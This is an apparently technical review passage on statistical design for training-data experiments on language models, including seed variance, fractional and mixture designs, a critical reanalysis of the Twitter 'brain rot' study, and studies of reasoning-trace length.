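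Estimates of σ are rough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates a 95 per cent interval for σ from its three runs, and it stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the paper's estimate of 4.4 points is correct, it would have needed about 11 runs per recipe for a 90 per cent chance of detecting its largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, describes even an estimate from six runs as accurate only to an order of magnitude. In one of its comparisons, the number of seeds needed fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours, so using an estimate of σ from another study is risky.

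The number of runs needed can also depend on what is measured. In the three runs that differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, the typical length of the model's written reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. A researcher studying reduced reasoning may therefore need fewer runs to detect a change in its length than a change in accuracy, although a long explanation can still be a bad one.

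Repeating a run with different seeds does not account for chance in which training examples were sampled. If all the runs in a cell use the same 4,000 short posts, a peculiarity of those posts, such as a joke that occurs in hundreds of them, will affect every run. More seeds then give a more precise estimate of the effect of those particular posts. To generalise to short posts as a whole, the researcher has to draw a fresh sample for each run, so that the variation between runs includes the variation between samples.

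### Fractional designs

Five properties with two levels each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. A fractional design tests only a chosen subset of these combinations, but this causes aliasing, which means that researchers cannot separate some effects from each other.

The comparison of opposite corners is the simplest example. It uses the half of a two-by-two design in which *x*₁*x*₂ = +1. In both cells *x*₁ equals *x*₂, so the columns for shortness and popularity are identical. In general, according to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), a fraction estimates the signed sum of the aliased effects. Here that sum is the main effect of shortness plus the main effect of popularity, as in the corner identity. For the other two corners, the difference between short unpopular and long popular posts equals the main effect of shortness minus that of popularity: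 70 − 65 = 5 = −10 − (−15).

With more factors, researchers can choose a fraction that mixes the effects they care about only with effects that are probably small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five switches that change a small language model or its training:

- G adds a gate to the attention layers, which let the model combine information from different tokens.
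- M changes the optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, to one called Muon.
- S adds extra normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.
- E adds "experts", small networks of which only a few process each token.
- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory.

None of these is a property of the training data, and every run used the same web corpus. The arithmetic would be the same for data properties such as length, tone, correctness, topic and format.

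Sengupta ran the 16 of the 32 combinations that have one, three or five switches on. In these combinations the product of the five codes is always +1, so *x*_G always equals *x*_M*x*_S*x*_E*x*_H. The main effect of the gate is therefore aliased with the four-way interaction of the other switches, and the interaction of G and M is aliased with the three-way interaction of S, E and H. The resolution of a design is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant, so this design has resolution V. A design of resolution III mixes main effects with two-way interactions, and the opposite-corner comparison, which has resolution II, mixes main effects with each other.

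Each combination ran with two seeds, for 32 runs in all. The outcome was the loss on text outside the training set. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.0036, which gave a margin of ±0.0043 for each estimated effect. Experts lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the recurrent memory by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made no clear difference. Six of the ten two-way interactions exceeded the margin. Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine.

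This overstates the recurrent memory's benefit. Its interaction with Muon was +0.0122, so by Yates's rule the memory lowered the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with Muon, about half as much. This assumes that the aliased three-way interaction is negligible.

That assumption may not hold throughout the study. In a separate comparison with the first seed, adding the gate to a model with all the switches off lowered the loss by 0.019, whereas the main effects and two-way interactions estimated from the same seed imply a change of less than 0.001. The discrepancy is about four times the standard deviation expected from run noise, so interactions among three or more switches probably contributed. Identifying which ones would take runs from the other half of the design, not repeats of the same 16 combinations.

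A fraction also saves fewer runs than it seems to. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* cites the result that a fraction and a full design with the same number of units are equally precise if each effect is the same for every unit. Sengupta could have run all 32 combinations once each, with the same precision and no aliasing. The repeats did provide a direct measurement of the noise. An earlier estimate from one seed, which assumed that most effects were zero, put the standard deviation near 0.020. That was almost six times too high, so the benefit of normalisation was not detected. In experiments on data, a fraction also lets researchers build only 16 datasets instead of 32.

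Shorter training runs also save compute. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) tested five training settings with a 16-cell half fraction. Doubling the batch size raised the error by 0.185 bits per byte after two minutes of training, 0.082 after five minutes and 0.035 after ten, so a short run can greatly overstate an effect in a longer one. Another setting, which controls how the step size shrinks at the end of training, seemed to matter in the two-minute test with one seed (0.045) but not in the longer tests with five seeds. Chavarro Polania attributes this change to replication, but longer training also reduced the other effects, so it could explain part of the change.

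Choosing a fraction by hand becomes difficult as the number of factors grows. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, proved that switching each factor on at random with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating main effects and interactions up to any fixed order. They had in mind experiments on cells, which are far more plentiful than training runs. Ten properties have 10 main effects and 45 two-way interactions, so estimating all of these and the average would take at least 56 runs, even without repeats.

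### Proportions that sum to one

Many questions about training data concern proportions, such as the share of a corpus that comes from social media. The shares must sum to one, so raising one means lowering at least one other, and the effect depends on which sources are reduced. Suppose that models trained entirely on posts, essays or manuals would score 50, 70 and 60 respectively, and that models trained on mixtures score the weighted average. Moving 20 per cent of the corpus from essays to posts would lower the score by 4 points, while moving 20 per cent from manuals to posts would lower it by 2.

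Statisticians developed mixture designs for problems like this, such as recipes in which the ingredients must add up to a whole. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply them to pretraining data. Their model is

*y* = Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + ε

where *x*ᵢ is now the share of source *i*. There is no constant term, because the shares already sum to one and a constant would duplicate them. Each βᵢ is the fitted result for training on source *i* alone, and βᵢⱼ measures how far a mixture of two sources departs from their weighted average. If β for posts and essays were +16 in the example, a half-and-half mixture would score 60 + 16 × ½ × ½ = 64.

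Mao and Du fitted this model to 512 existing runs from the RegMix project, which trained very small models on different mixtures of 17 sources. Adding the two-way terms improved the fit significantly. The four largest interactions all lowered the loss, and each paired general web text with a specialised source (scientific papers, biomedical articles, legal documents or computer code). These specialised sources looked unfavourable in the part of the model without interactions, so a developer who judged each source separately might have removed useful text.

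Including interactions also improved predictions for larger models. For 64 mixtures tested on models with 1 billion parameters, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.879 to 0.975. Mao and Du then used simulations to compare RegMix's random mixtures with deliberately chosen ones. The chosen mixtures mostly gave each source a share of 0, one half or 1, and needed about a quarter fewer runs to rank mixtures equally well. However, the simulated results came from the fitted model, so the reduction depends on how closely that model describes real training.

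A mixture design still attributes effects to sources, each of which bundles many properties. Mutually exclusive categories, such as short, medium and long posts, require a mixture design, but properties that can overlap don't. For example, a researcher can run an ordinary two-by-two experiment by independently setting the share of short posts and the share of popular posts, each to 20 or 80 per cent.

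### Several experiments in one training run

Because full pretraining is expensive, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) combined ten experiments in a single run. The run trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 1.8 per cent of those tokens. One experiment added texts about fictional entities and later tested whether the model knew the facts in them. Another replaced 0.09 per cent of the data with synthetic mathematics problems and tested the model on similar ones. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all reproduced the main findings. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments did not target, the model scored 55.15 per cent, against 55.51 per cent for a comparable model trained without the experiments.

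This works only if the experiments don't interfere. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if each experiment's outcome has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. Checking this fully would require many pretraining runs, so they approximate it in four steps:

1. Take a partly trained model and continue training it briefly, with one experiment's data making up about 1 per cent of the text.
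2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
3. Return to the same starting model and repeat this for each of the other experiments.
4. Do it once more with the data from all the experiments together.

The result is a table of how each experiment affects every outcome. To see whether the method could detect interference, they first tried it on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. When they tested the ten experiments, they found that none significantly affected another's outcome, though they considered the test unsuitable for one of the ten, which concerned memorised text. Brief training may also miss interference that builds up over a full run. They warned that experiments may well interfere if they target similar behaviours or change a large part of the data.

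A single training run could separate the effects of length and popular style if each text has its own outcome. A researcher could invent 400 facts, present 100 of them in each of the four combinations of length and style, and then test which facts the model learned. The researcher would still need further runs to show that the result does not depend on the seed. This design would not work for a general trait such as skipping reasoning steps, because all the texts would affect the same trait and the run would yield only one measurement of it, for the mixture as a whole.

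## The Twitter/X experiment: popularity, length and quality

"Brain rot" is the mental decline that supposedly comes from consuming too much trivial online content. Xing and colleagues tested whether training on such content causes a similar decline in language models. They compared viral posts with long ones, and also compared posts by judged quality. They measured the models' personality and safety, and made one attempt to separate the effect of length from that of popularity.

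### Selecting the posts

The researchers used a million posts from *twitter100m_tweets*, a public dataset of 88 million posts with counts of likes, replies, retweets and quotes. Their first selection, M1, was based on engagement and produced the short viral posts and long control posts described earlier.

The paper is inconsistent about how popular the control posts could be. The criterion is zero interactions in an appendix but up to 500 in the methods section. The limit of 500 fits the size of the control set better. About 13,000 posts in a million have over 100 tokens, the minimum for the set. If 43 per cent of those had no interactions, as in the corpus generally, that 43 per cent would have to average 220 tokens to supply the set's 1.22 million.

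Few posts are over 100 tokens long. Twitter limited ordinary posts to 280 characters, and to 140 before late 2017. English prose takes about four characters per token, so a 280-character post of prose has about 70 tokens. Posts of over 100 tokens are probably full of links, user names and hashtags, which break into many small tokens. Near-duplicates made up 20.6 per cent of the control set and 5.7 per cent of the viral set, so some control posts may be automated.

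The second selection, M2, is based on quality. GPT-4o-mini labelled each post as junk or high quality, using a prompt that listed conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about holidays as signs of junk. The prompt also listed extreme brevity without context, which ties the quality label to length. Three human annotators agreed with 76 per cent of the labels in a sample where guessing would have matched about half.

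For each selection, Xing and colleagues mixed the junk and control posts to make datasets with 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent junk. They trained four models on each mixture: Llama 3 8B Instruct, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 4B. They trained each model on its posts three times and then applied the instruction tuning. The baseline model received only the instruction tuning. The paper reports one score per condition and no repeats with different seeds.

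### Reasoning and long texts

The reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a prompt to think step by step. The researchers tested long-context ability with RULER, a group of 13 tasks, one of which is to pick out the most common words in a long text. They published two versions of the scores for Llama, one in the main text and one in the appendix. In per cent, these are:

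| Share of viral posts | Reasoning, main text | Reasoning, appendix | Word extraction, main text | Word extraction, appendix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 74.9 | 72.1 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 73.4 | 71.2 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 68.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 67.2 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 57.2 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Baseline | 77.2 | 77.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

The two versions report the same scores for pure viral posts and for the quality-based mixtures, but different scores for the M1 mixtures that included control posts. This pattern would fit the researchers having changed the M1 control set and retrained those models, which may also explain why there are two rules for the control set's popularity.

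In both versions, scores fell as the share of viral posts rose, with one small exception in word extraction. The decline was not proportional to that share. According to the appendix figures, replacing the last fifth of control posts accounted for 6.9 of the 14.9 points lost in reasoning. Most of the drop in word extraction came as the share of viral posts rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

The other three models also scored lower on reasoning after training on only viral posts than after training on only control posts, by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.7 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. On the same science questions without the step-by-step prompt, Llama did worse after viral posts at each of three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. Xing and colleagues submitted the study to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. No independent team appears to have published a replication,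 so the agreement across models and learning rates is the best evidence that the overall difference is not due to chance.

How much of the decline can be attributed to the viral posts depends on the comparison. Training Llama on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, also lowered its reasoning score, to 66.6. Ordinary web text thus accounts for 10.6 of the 20 points between the baseline and the viral model. A random sample of posts gave 66.8, almost the same as C4, but the overall RULER score was 90.3 for C4 and 76.4 for random posts. Ordinary posts seem to harm the handling of long texts in a way that web pages don't, while their effect on reasoning may be what any brief continual pretraining with this recipe would produce.

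This makes the quality-based results look weaker. Llama scored 67.7 in reasoning after training on posts labelled junk and 76.6 after training on posts labelled high quality. The junk posts did no more harm than C4. Mixing in 20 per cent of high-quality posts raised the score to 77.6, slightly above the baseline. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), an article from the university where some of the researchers work, attributes the decline to "frivolous online content". Yet the posts that GPT-4o-mini had judged frivolous did less damage than the posts that the researchers selected without regard to content.

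### Personality scores

To measure personality, the researchers used TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire for language models adapted from psychological tests for people. Its scores run from 0 to 100. After pure viral posts, Llama scored 75.7 for psychopathy, compared with 2.2 at baseline. The full results are less orderly:

| Share of viral posts | Narcissism, main text | Narcissism, appendix | Psychopathy, main text | Psychopathy, appendix |
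|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 18.9 | 21.9 | 33.5 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 21.8 | 30.0 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 29.9 | 24.0 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 21.8 | 28.3 | 55.8 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 47.0 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Baseline | 33.5 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Training on the control posts alone raised psychopathy from 2.2 to 33.5 or, by the appendix figures, 39.7. The appendix figures give a rise of 37.5 points, slightly more than the further 36.0 between the control model and the viral one. About half of the total increase therefore does not come from posts being short or viral. It could come from Twitter text in general or from continual pretraining of any kind. A personality score for the model trained on C4 would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers report only its reasoning, long-context and safety scores.

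Narcissism moved in the opposite direction at first. The control posts lowered it well below the baseline, and it stayed below the baseline in every mixture until the posts were all viral.

Scores also change irregularly from one mixture to the next. In the main text, narcissism drops from 29.9 to 21.8 as the viral share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. In the appendix, psychopathy falls by 10 points between 20 and 50 per cent and then jumps by almost 45. At 50 per cent viral posts, the two versions give psychopathy scores of 57.2 and 29.4. Either the score is very sensitive to which control posts the model is trained on, or it varies a lot from run to run. Either way, a single series of five runs can't establish a dose-response curve. The quality-based series is no smoother. Psychopathy is 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80 per cent junk and 46.1 with only junk.

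The other models did not develop psychopathy scores close to Llama's. After training on viral posts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 12.2 and Qwen3 4B scored 2.1. The control models scored lower, at 0.3, 4.4 and 0.8 respectively. Qwen3 4B's baseline score was 21.5, so both sets of posts almost eliminated the trait in that model.

Even in Llama, the answers were not consistently hostile. The viral model's agreeableness fell from 75.6 to 64.3, but its conscientiousness stayed close to the baseline at 89.8, and its openness and extroversion rose. The questionnaire only recorded which options the model picked, and the researchers did not test whether it behaved callously in conversation. They did measure compliance with harmful requests, which rose after training on viral posts, but also after training on every other kind of text they tried, except the long posts in one run.

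Xing and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tone of the posts by running classifiers on 5,000 posts from each set. The viral posts had more toxicity, insults and anger than the control posts, and used "I" and "me" more often. They call these features potential mediators, meaning that the posts may change the model through them, but do not claim to have shown that the features cause the change.

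Their own figures count against tone as the whole explanation. The viral posts and the posts labelled junk are almost equally hostile on average:

| | Viral posts | Posts labelled junk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| Insults | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Anger | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| First-person singular | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Llama's narcissism afterwards | 47.0 | 20.9 |
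| Llama's psychopathy afterwards | 75.7 | 46.1 |

If average tone determined personality, the two models should have had similar scores. Something else about the viral posts may matter, or the scores may be too noisy to compare. Separate tests of length and popularity could have narrowed this down, but the researchers ran them only for reasoning, long contexts and safety, so the study doesn't show whether length or popularity caused the personality changes.

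### How the reasoning failed

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers on the science questions into five kinds of failure. The first three count as thought skipping:

- No thinking: the model answers without any reasoning.
- No plan: it reasons, but without first breaking the problem into steps.
- Skipped steps: it sets out a plan and leaves part of it undone.
- Wrong logic: it follows a flawed plan.
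- Factual error: it makes a false claim about the subject.

To find out whether short text alone leads to thought skipping, they compared the viral model with a model trained on posts of under 30 tokens regardless of popularity. They published the results as percentages of each model's errors, which correspond to these numbers of questions:

| | Short posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---:|---:|
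| No thinking | 120 | 375 |
| No plan | 144 | 53 |
| Skipped steps | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong logic | 2 | 8 |
| Factual error | 134 | 59 |
| All errors | 402 | 501 |

Thought skipping accounts for 66 per cent of the first model's errors and 87 per cent of the second's. The difference is larger for answers with no reasoning at all, which make up 30 per cent of the first model's errors and 75 per cent of the second's. Errors with no reasoning rose by 255 while total errors rose by only 99, so many of the added cases must be questions that both models got wrong in different ways. Factual errors fell by more than half, probably because a model that writes no reasoning cannot state a false fact in it.

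These counts cover only wrong answers. In the researchers' first analysis, every model, including the baseline and control models, skipped its reasoning in over 70 per cent of its errors. To show that skipping caused the extra errors, one would also need to know how often each model skipped its reasoning and still answered correctly. If the viral model answered nearly everything without reasoning, its correct answers would usually lack reasoning too, and answering directly would explain the lost accuracy. If it skipped mainly on the questions it got wrong, it may have stopped reasoning where it could not proceed.

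### Attempts to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues suspected at first that the viral model had lost the habit of writing out its reasoning but could still reason if reminded. They gave it a description of the faults in its answer and asked for a revision. When the viral model wrote this description itself, it skipped less reasoning but made more errors than without the reminder. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the description, the viral model skipped less reasoning and made fewer errors, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as often as the baseline. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so the improvement does not show that the viral model's own reasoning ability was intact.

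The researchers then increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the viral posts. Separately, they continued pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning helped more, but the best result was still 17.3 points below the baseline in reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER. The viral model had started 20.0 points below in reasoning and 22.9 on RULER, so training recovered more than half of the long-context loss but very little of the reasoning loss.

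An earlier stage of the experiment showed a similar contrast. Before instruction tuning, the viral and control models were 51 points apart on RULER. Tuning on the usual 5,000 examples narrowed that gap to 19 points, but it widened the gap on the science questions without step-by-step prompting, from 5.2 to 7.1 points. Much of the difficulty with long contexts seems to have been a failure to follow instructions, which instruction examples can correct.

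The researchers infer from the remaining gap that the damage is deeply internalised, but the gap may instead reflect their choice of remedy. The 50,000 tuning examples average about 117 tokens each, question and answer together, which leaves little room for worked reasoning. The tuning may even do some harm. The appendix gives two baseline scores for the science questions without step-by-step prompting, 53.2 and 47.5, and the higher one probably belongs to the model before any tuning. A fairer test of whether the damage is permanent would fine-tune the viral model on long worked solutions.

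### Length against popularity

The researchers tried to separate length from popularity by selecting posts by one property at a time. For length, they compared posts of under 30 tokens with posts of over 100. For popularity, they compared posts with over 500 interactions with posts that had none. The table gives Llama's results after training on each kind of text, including the extra comparisons. A higher safety score means greater compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test.

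| Training text | Reasoning | RULER | Safety risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long posts | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Long control posts, main text | 74.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 |
| Long control posts, appendix | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Posts with no interactions | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
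| Popular posts | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |

Selecting by length lowered the reasoning score by 10.0 points, and selecting by popularity lowered it by 16.6. Selecting by both lowered it by 17.6 points using the control in the main text and by 14.9 using the control in the appendix. Xing and colleagues conclude that popularity matters more for reasoning and length matters more for long contexts.

The separate effects, −10.0 and −16.6, add up to −26.6, well beyond the effect of selecting by both. Without noise, balanced main effects would add up to exactly the combined effect, so these two are not balanced main effects, or were measured with noise, or both. There are three likely reasons for the mismatch, and all three may apply.

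The sets were unbalanced. So few posts pass 500 interactions that the short and long sets both consist almost entirely of less popular posts. The −10.0 is therefore close to the effect of shortness among less popular posts, not an average over less popular and popular ones. The popularity comparison used posts of every length. If length and popularity are unrelated, about a quarter of its tokens came from posts of up to 30 tokens and only 4 per cent from posts of over 100.

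Replacing long posts with short ones lowers the reasoning score from 75.2 to 65.2, and using short popular posts lowers it further to 57.2. The total drop of 18.0 is close to the 17.6 measured directly. The separate effects of length and popularity add up to more than this because popularity lowered the score by only about 8 points among short posts but by 16.6 among posts of all lengths. Taken at face value, the two properties overlap. Shortness lowers the score among ordinary posts but not among popular ones, where the set of all lengths scored slightly worse than the short set.

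The identity could also fail because scores do not change in proportion to the share of viral posts. With 80 per cent viral posts, the reasoning score in the appendix version was 64.1, whereas a proportional response would have given 60.2. If a small share of milder posts limits the decline this much, a set that is half popular and half unpopular need not score midway between the two pure sets. A comparison of mixed sets would then differ from the average of comparisons between pure ones, even if the mixed sets were perfectly balanced.

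The third possibility is chance. The discrepancy of 9.0 points (11.7 with the appendix control) combines the results of six training runs, so its standard deviation is √6 times that of a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the discrepancy's standard deviation is 10.8 points and its size would be unremarkable. Chance would be a poor explanation if the standard deviation of a single run were 2 points, since the discrepancy's would then be 4.9. The standard deviation between runs in this experiment is unknown.

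If the looser rule for popularity applied, two of the control sets were nearly the same, because about 97 per cent of the long posts would also qualify as main-text control posts. The two sets' reasoning scores differ by 0.3 points and their RULER scores by 0.4, but their safety scores differ by 16.4. This suggests that the safety results are too noisy to attribute to either property, though a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

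The ranking of popularity above length is also uncertain. The two reasoning effects differ by 6.6 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is twice that of a single run. Different cut-offs could reverse the ranking too. The researchers compared the most popular 3 per cent of posts with the least popular 43 per cent, and the shortest half with the longest 1 per cent.

The most reliable comparison is between short posts and short popular posts, because every post in both sets is under 30 tokens and the sets have the same total number of tokens. In the researchers' error analysis, the model trained on short posts answered 770 questions correctly and the model trained on short popular posts answered 671, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. That is about four times the sampling error from the limited number of questions, though again each model is a single run. If the difference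 holds up, brevity cannot be the only cause, and something in the wording of popular posts makes a model reason less.

The researchers ruled out a poorer vocabulary as a cause. They divided the number of distinct tokens in each set by the total and got 0.0353 for the viral posts and 0.0326 for the control posts. They take this as evidence that the cause is incoherence, unreliable facts or poor reasoning in the posts, but they measured none of those. The ratio is also a poor measure of stock phrases, since a text can repeat the same phrases constantly and still use many different words.

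### The missing posts

The study has no set of long popular posts, and its sample of a million posts probably contains too few to make one. The full dataset of 88 million posts probably contains enough. At the estimated rate of about 370 per million, it would include about 32,500 long popular posts, with at least 3.2 million tokens in total. Even if the English filter removed three-fifths of them, enough would remain for a set of 1.22 million tokens. A model trained on this set should score near 54 in reasoning if popularity does harm at any length, and near 75 if popular posts are harmful only when they are short.

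The dataset also records who wrote each post, so researchers could compare popular and ignored posts by the same people. This would remove differences between famous and obscure authors, which the current comparison includes. Each extra set of posts would take one short training run per seed. Repeating the runs on the existing sets with several seeds would show how many of the differences in the table are real.

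## Which features of training text change how much a model reasons

The model that Xing and colleagues trained on viral posts wrote less reasoning and got more questions wrong. Other experiments show that these two changes don't always occur together. In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on reasoning traces, the long passages of working that a reasoning model writes before its answer and closes with an end marker. The traces usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher.

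### Tokens, steps and accuracy

Researchers can measure reasoning by the number of tokens a model writes before answering, the steps it plans and completes, or the accuracy of its answers. An average token count combines how often a model reasons with how long it reasons. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning on half the questions and none on the rest has the same average as one that always writes 1,000. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) therefore separates the two. One model reasoned on over 99 per cent of a set of programming problems throughout its adjustment, but its traces shrank from 2,144 to about 1,321 tokens and its score rose from 30.6 to 44.2. The adjustment also fitted the model to the task, so the shorter traces may not have caused the improvement.

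Using fewer tokens can even be a sign that the answer is right. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had reasoning models answer each question 20 times. On competition mathematics, one model with 32 billion parameters averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third of questions and 15,700 on the hardest third. But among attempts at the same question, the shortest trace was right 60.0 per cent of the time, a random one 55.5 per cent and the longest 37.8 per cent. Hard questions need more reasoning, but an unusually long attempt at a given question often means that the model has gone wrong. This model's wrong traces used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 352 times on average, compared with 95 times in correct ones.

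Wordiness itself seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares reasoning traces that follow the same plan and differ only in word count. In ordinary samples from a small Qwen model, longer traces were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. When the plan was held fixed, the correlation fell to about zero. On school mathematics problems, extra words still helped some models that had no reasoning training.

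Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) report in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that abandoned steps predict errors better than length does. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers and let the model continue from just before or just after an abandoned attempt. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 29.4 per cent of the time when the first such attempt was removed, compared with 20.9 per cent when it was kept. However, all these traces had eventually gone wrong, so returning to any earlier point might have helped. Cutting an equally long stretch of successful steps would have tested this. The experiment also examines how a model uses a trace while answering, which may differ from what it learns by training on one.

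### Choosing shorter traces for training

To study training, Hassid and colleagues generated ten traces for each of 1,000 questions with one teacher, QwQ-32B. They built three training sets by keeping the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question, then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on each set. The results on three mathematics competitions were:

| | Short traces | Random traces | Long traces |
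|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32B model: thinking tokens | 16,706 | 17,729 | 18,094 |
| 32B model: accuracy (%) | 57.9 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| 7B model: thinking tokens | 23,256 | 24,686 | 25,586 |
| 7B model: accuracy (%) | 18.0 | 18.2 | 16.8 |

This design holds the questions, the teacher and the number of examples fixed, but the short traces probably also backtrack less and reach the right answer more often, and they contain fewer tokens in total. Models trained on the short traces reasoned more briefly on every test, and any of these differences could have contributed. The larger model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the smaller model showed no such gain, and with one training run per set the rise could be chance. The results show no sign that shorter traces made the models less accurate.

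Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, seem to show the opposite. For OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data, they started with 12,000 examples and removed every trace above a length limit:

| Longest trace kept (tokens) | Average length | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 11,593 | 51.4 |
| 8,192 | 4,775 | 42.3 |
| 4,096 | 2,305 | 39.9 |
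| 2,048 | 1,343 | 34.2 |

They conclude that long reasoning in the data helps. But the filter removed whole examples, so the training sets shrank, and it probably removed the hardest questions first.

Another of their experiments compared two subsets of the same size, each containing 31,600 of 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. The average score was 41.6 with randomly chosen answers and 41.1 with the shortest answers, each with a standard error of 0.4. They also found that choosing questions that drew long answers from a language model worked better than choosing questions at random. The loss of examples and of hard questions could therefore explain much of the decline in the table. Length may still have contributed, since selecting the shortest answers may have shortened the traces less than the strict limits did.

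A change of teacher can also be mistaken for an effect of length. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on short traces from Google's Gemini with models trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, for the same 1,000 questions. The long traces made small models repeat themselves more, and in the smallest model endless repetition accounted for over 60 per cent of the wrong answers. But when Guha and colleagues compared the same two sets of traces, training on those from DeepSeek-R1 gave the higher score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems (95.4 against 93.0). The teachers differ in style and quality as well as length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

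### Traces without an ending

Cutting a trace short has a very different effect from choosing a short one. *s1* (2025), which introduced the 1,000 questions that Hassid and Zhang reused, compares a limit of 4,096 tokens per training example, which cut off 74 per cent of the examples, with a limit of 32,768, which cut off none. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained with the shorter limit used 20,721 thinking tokens, about three times as many as the other model's 6,984, and solved 30 per cent of the problems rather than 50 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the cut examples had often lost their answers, so the model had less practice in moving from reasoning to an answer.

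Truncation had a similar effect when Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, tried to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to stop earlier. They collected 10,709 of the model's own overlong traces, cut each at 20,000 tokens, inserted the end marker and had the model write an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples mixed with some of its earlier training data. A control run used 10,709 random examples from the earlier data instead of the truncated traces. The table gives the percentage of overlong answers, those with no end marker within 32,768 tokens:

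| Test | Before | Random examples | Truncated traces | Truncated traces, loss on markers only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 18.2 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 34.9 | 0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.0 | 24.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |

On GPQA Diamond, the truncated traces raised the rate from 18.2 to 49.6 per cent, but random examples also raised it, to 30.0 per cent. The truncated traces therefore account for 19.6 of the 31.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, the truncated traces seemed to help, but the random examples helped more. Compared with the control run, the truncated traces raised the rate by 15.5 to 19.6 points on all four tests.

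In the last column, the model trained on the same examples, but only the end marker and the token that closes the answer counted towards the loss. The model could no longer learn to imitate the reasoning, and almost all overlong answers disappeared. The questions and the long text were the same in both runs, so they are not enough on their own to cause overlong answers. The model must have learned something from predicting the traces. Teknium and colleagues suspect phrases such as a repeated "Alternatively", which can prompt more reasoning and are probably common in overlong traces. They noticed many loops in the data but did not measure them.

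Stopping early lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 35.4 per cent, but on GPQA Diamond only from 57.4 to 55.7. When the researchers moved the limit to 30,000 tokens, AIME accuracy returned to 55.4 per cent and overlong answers stayed near zero. Evidently, the first limit had interrupted useful reasoning and the second removed mostly fruitless reasoning.

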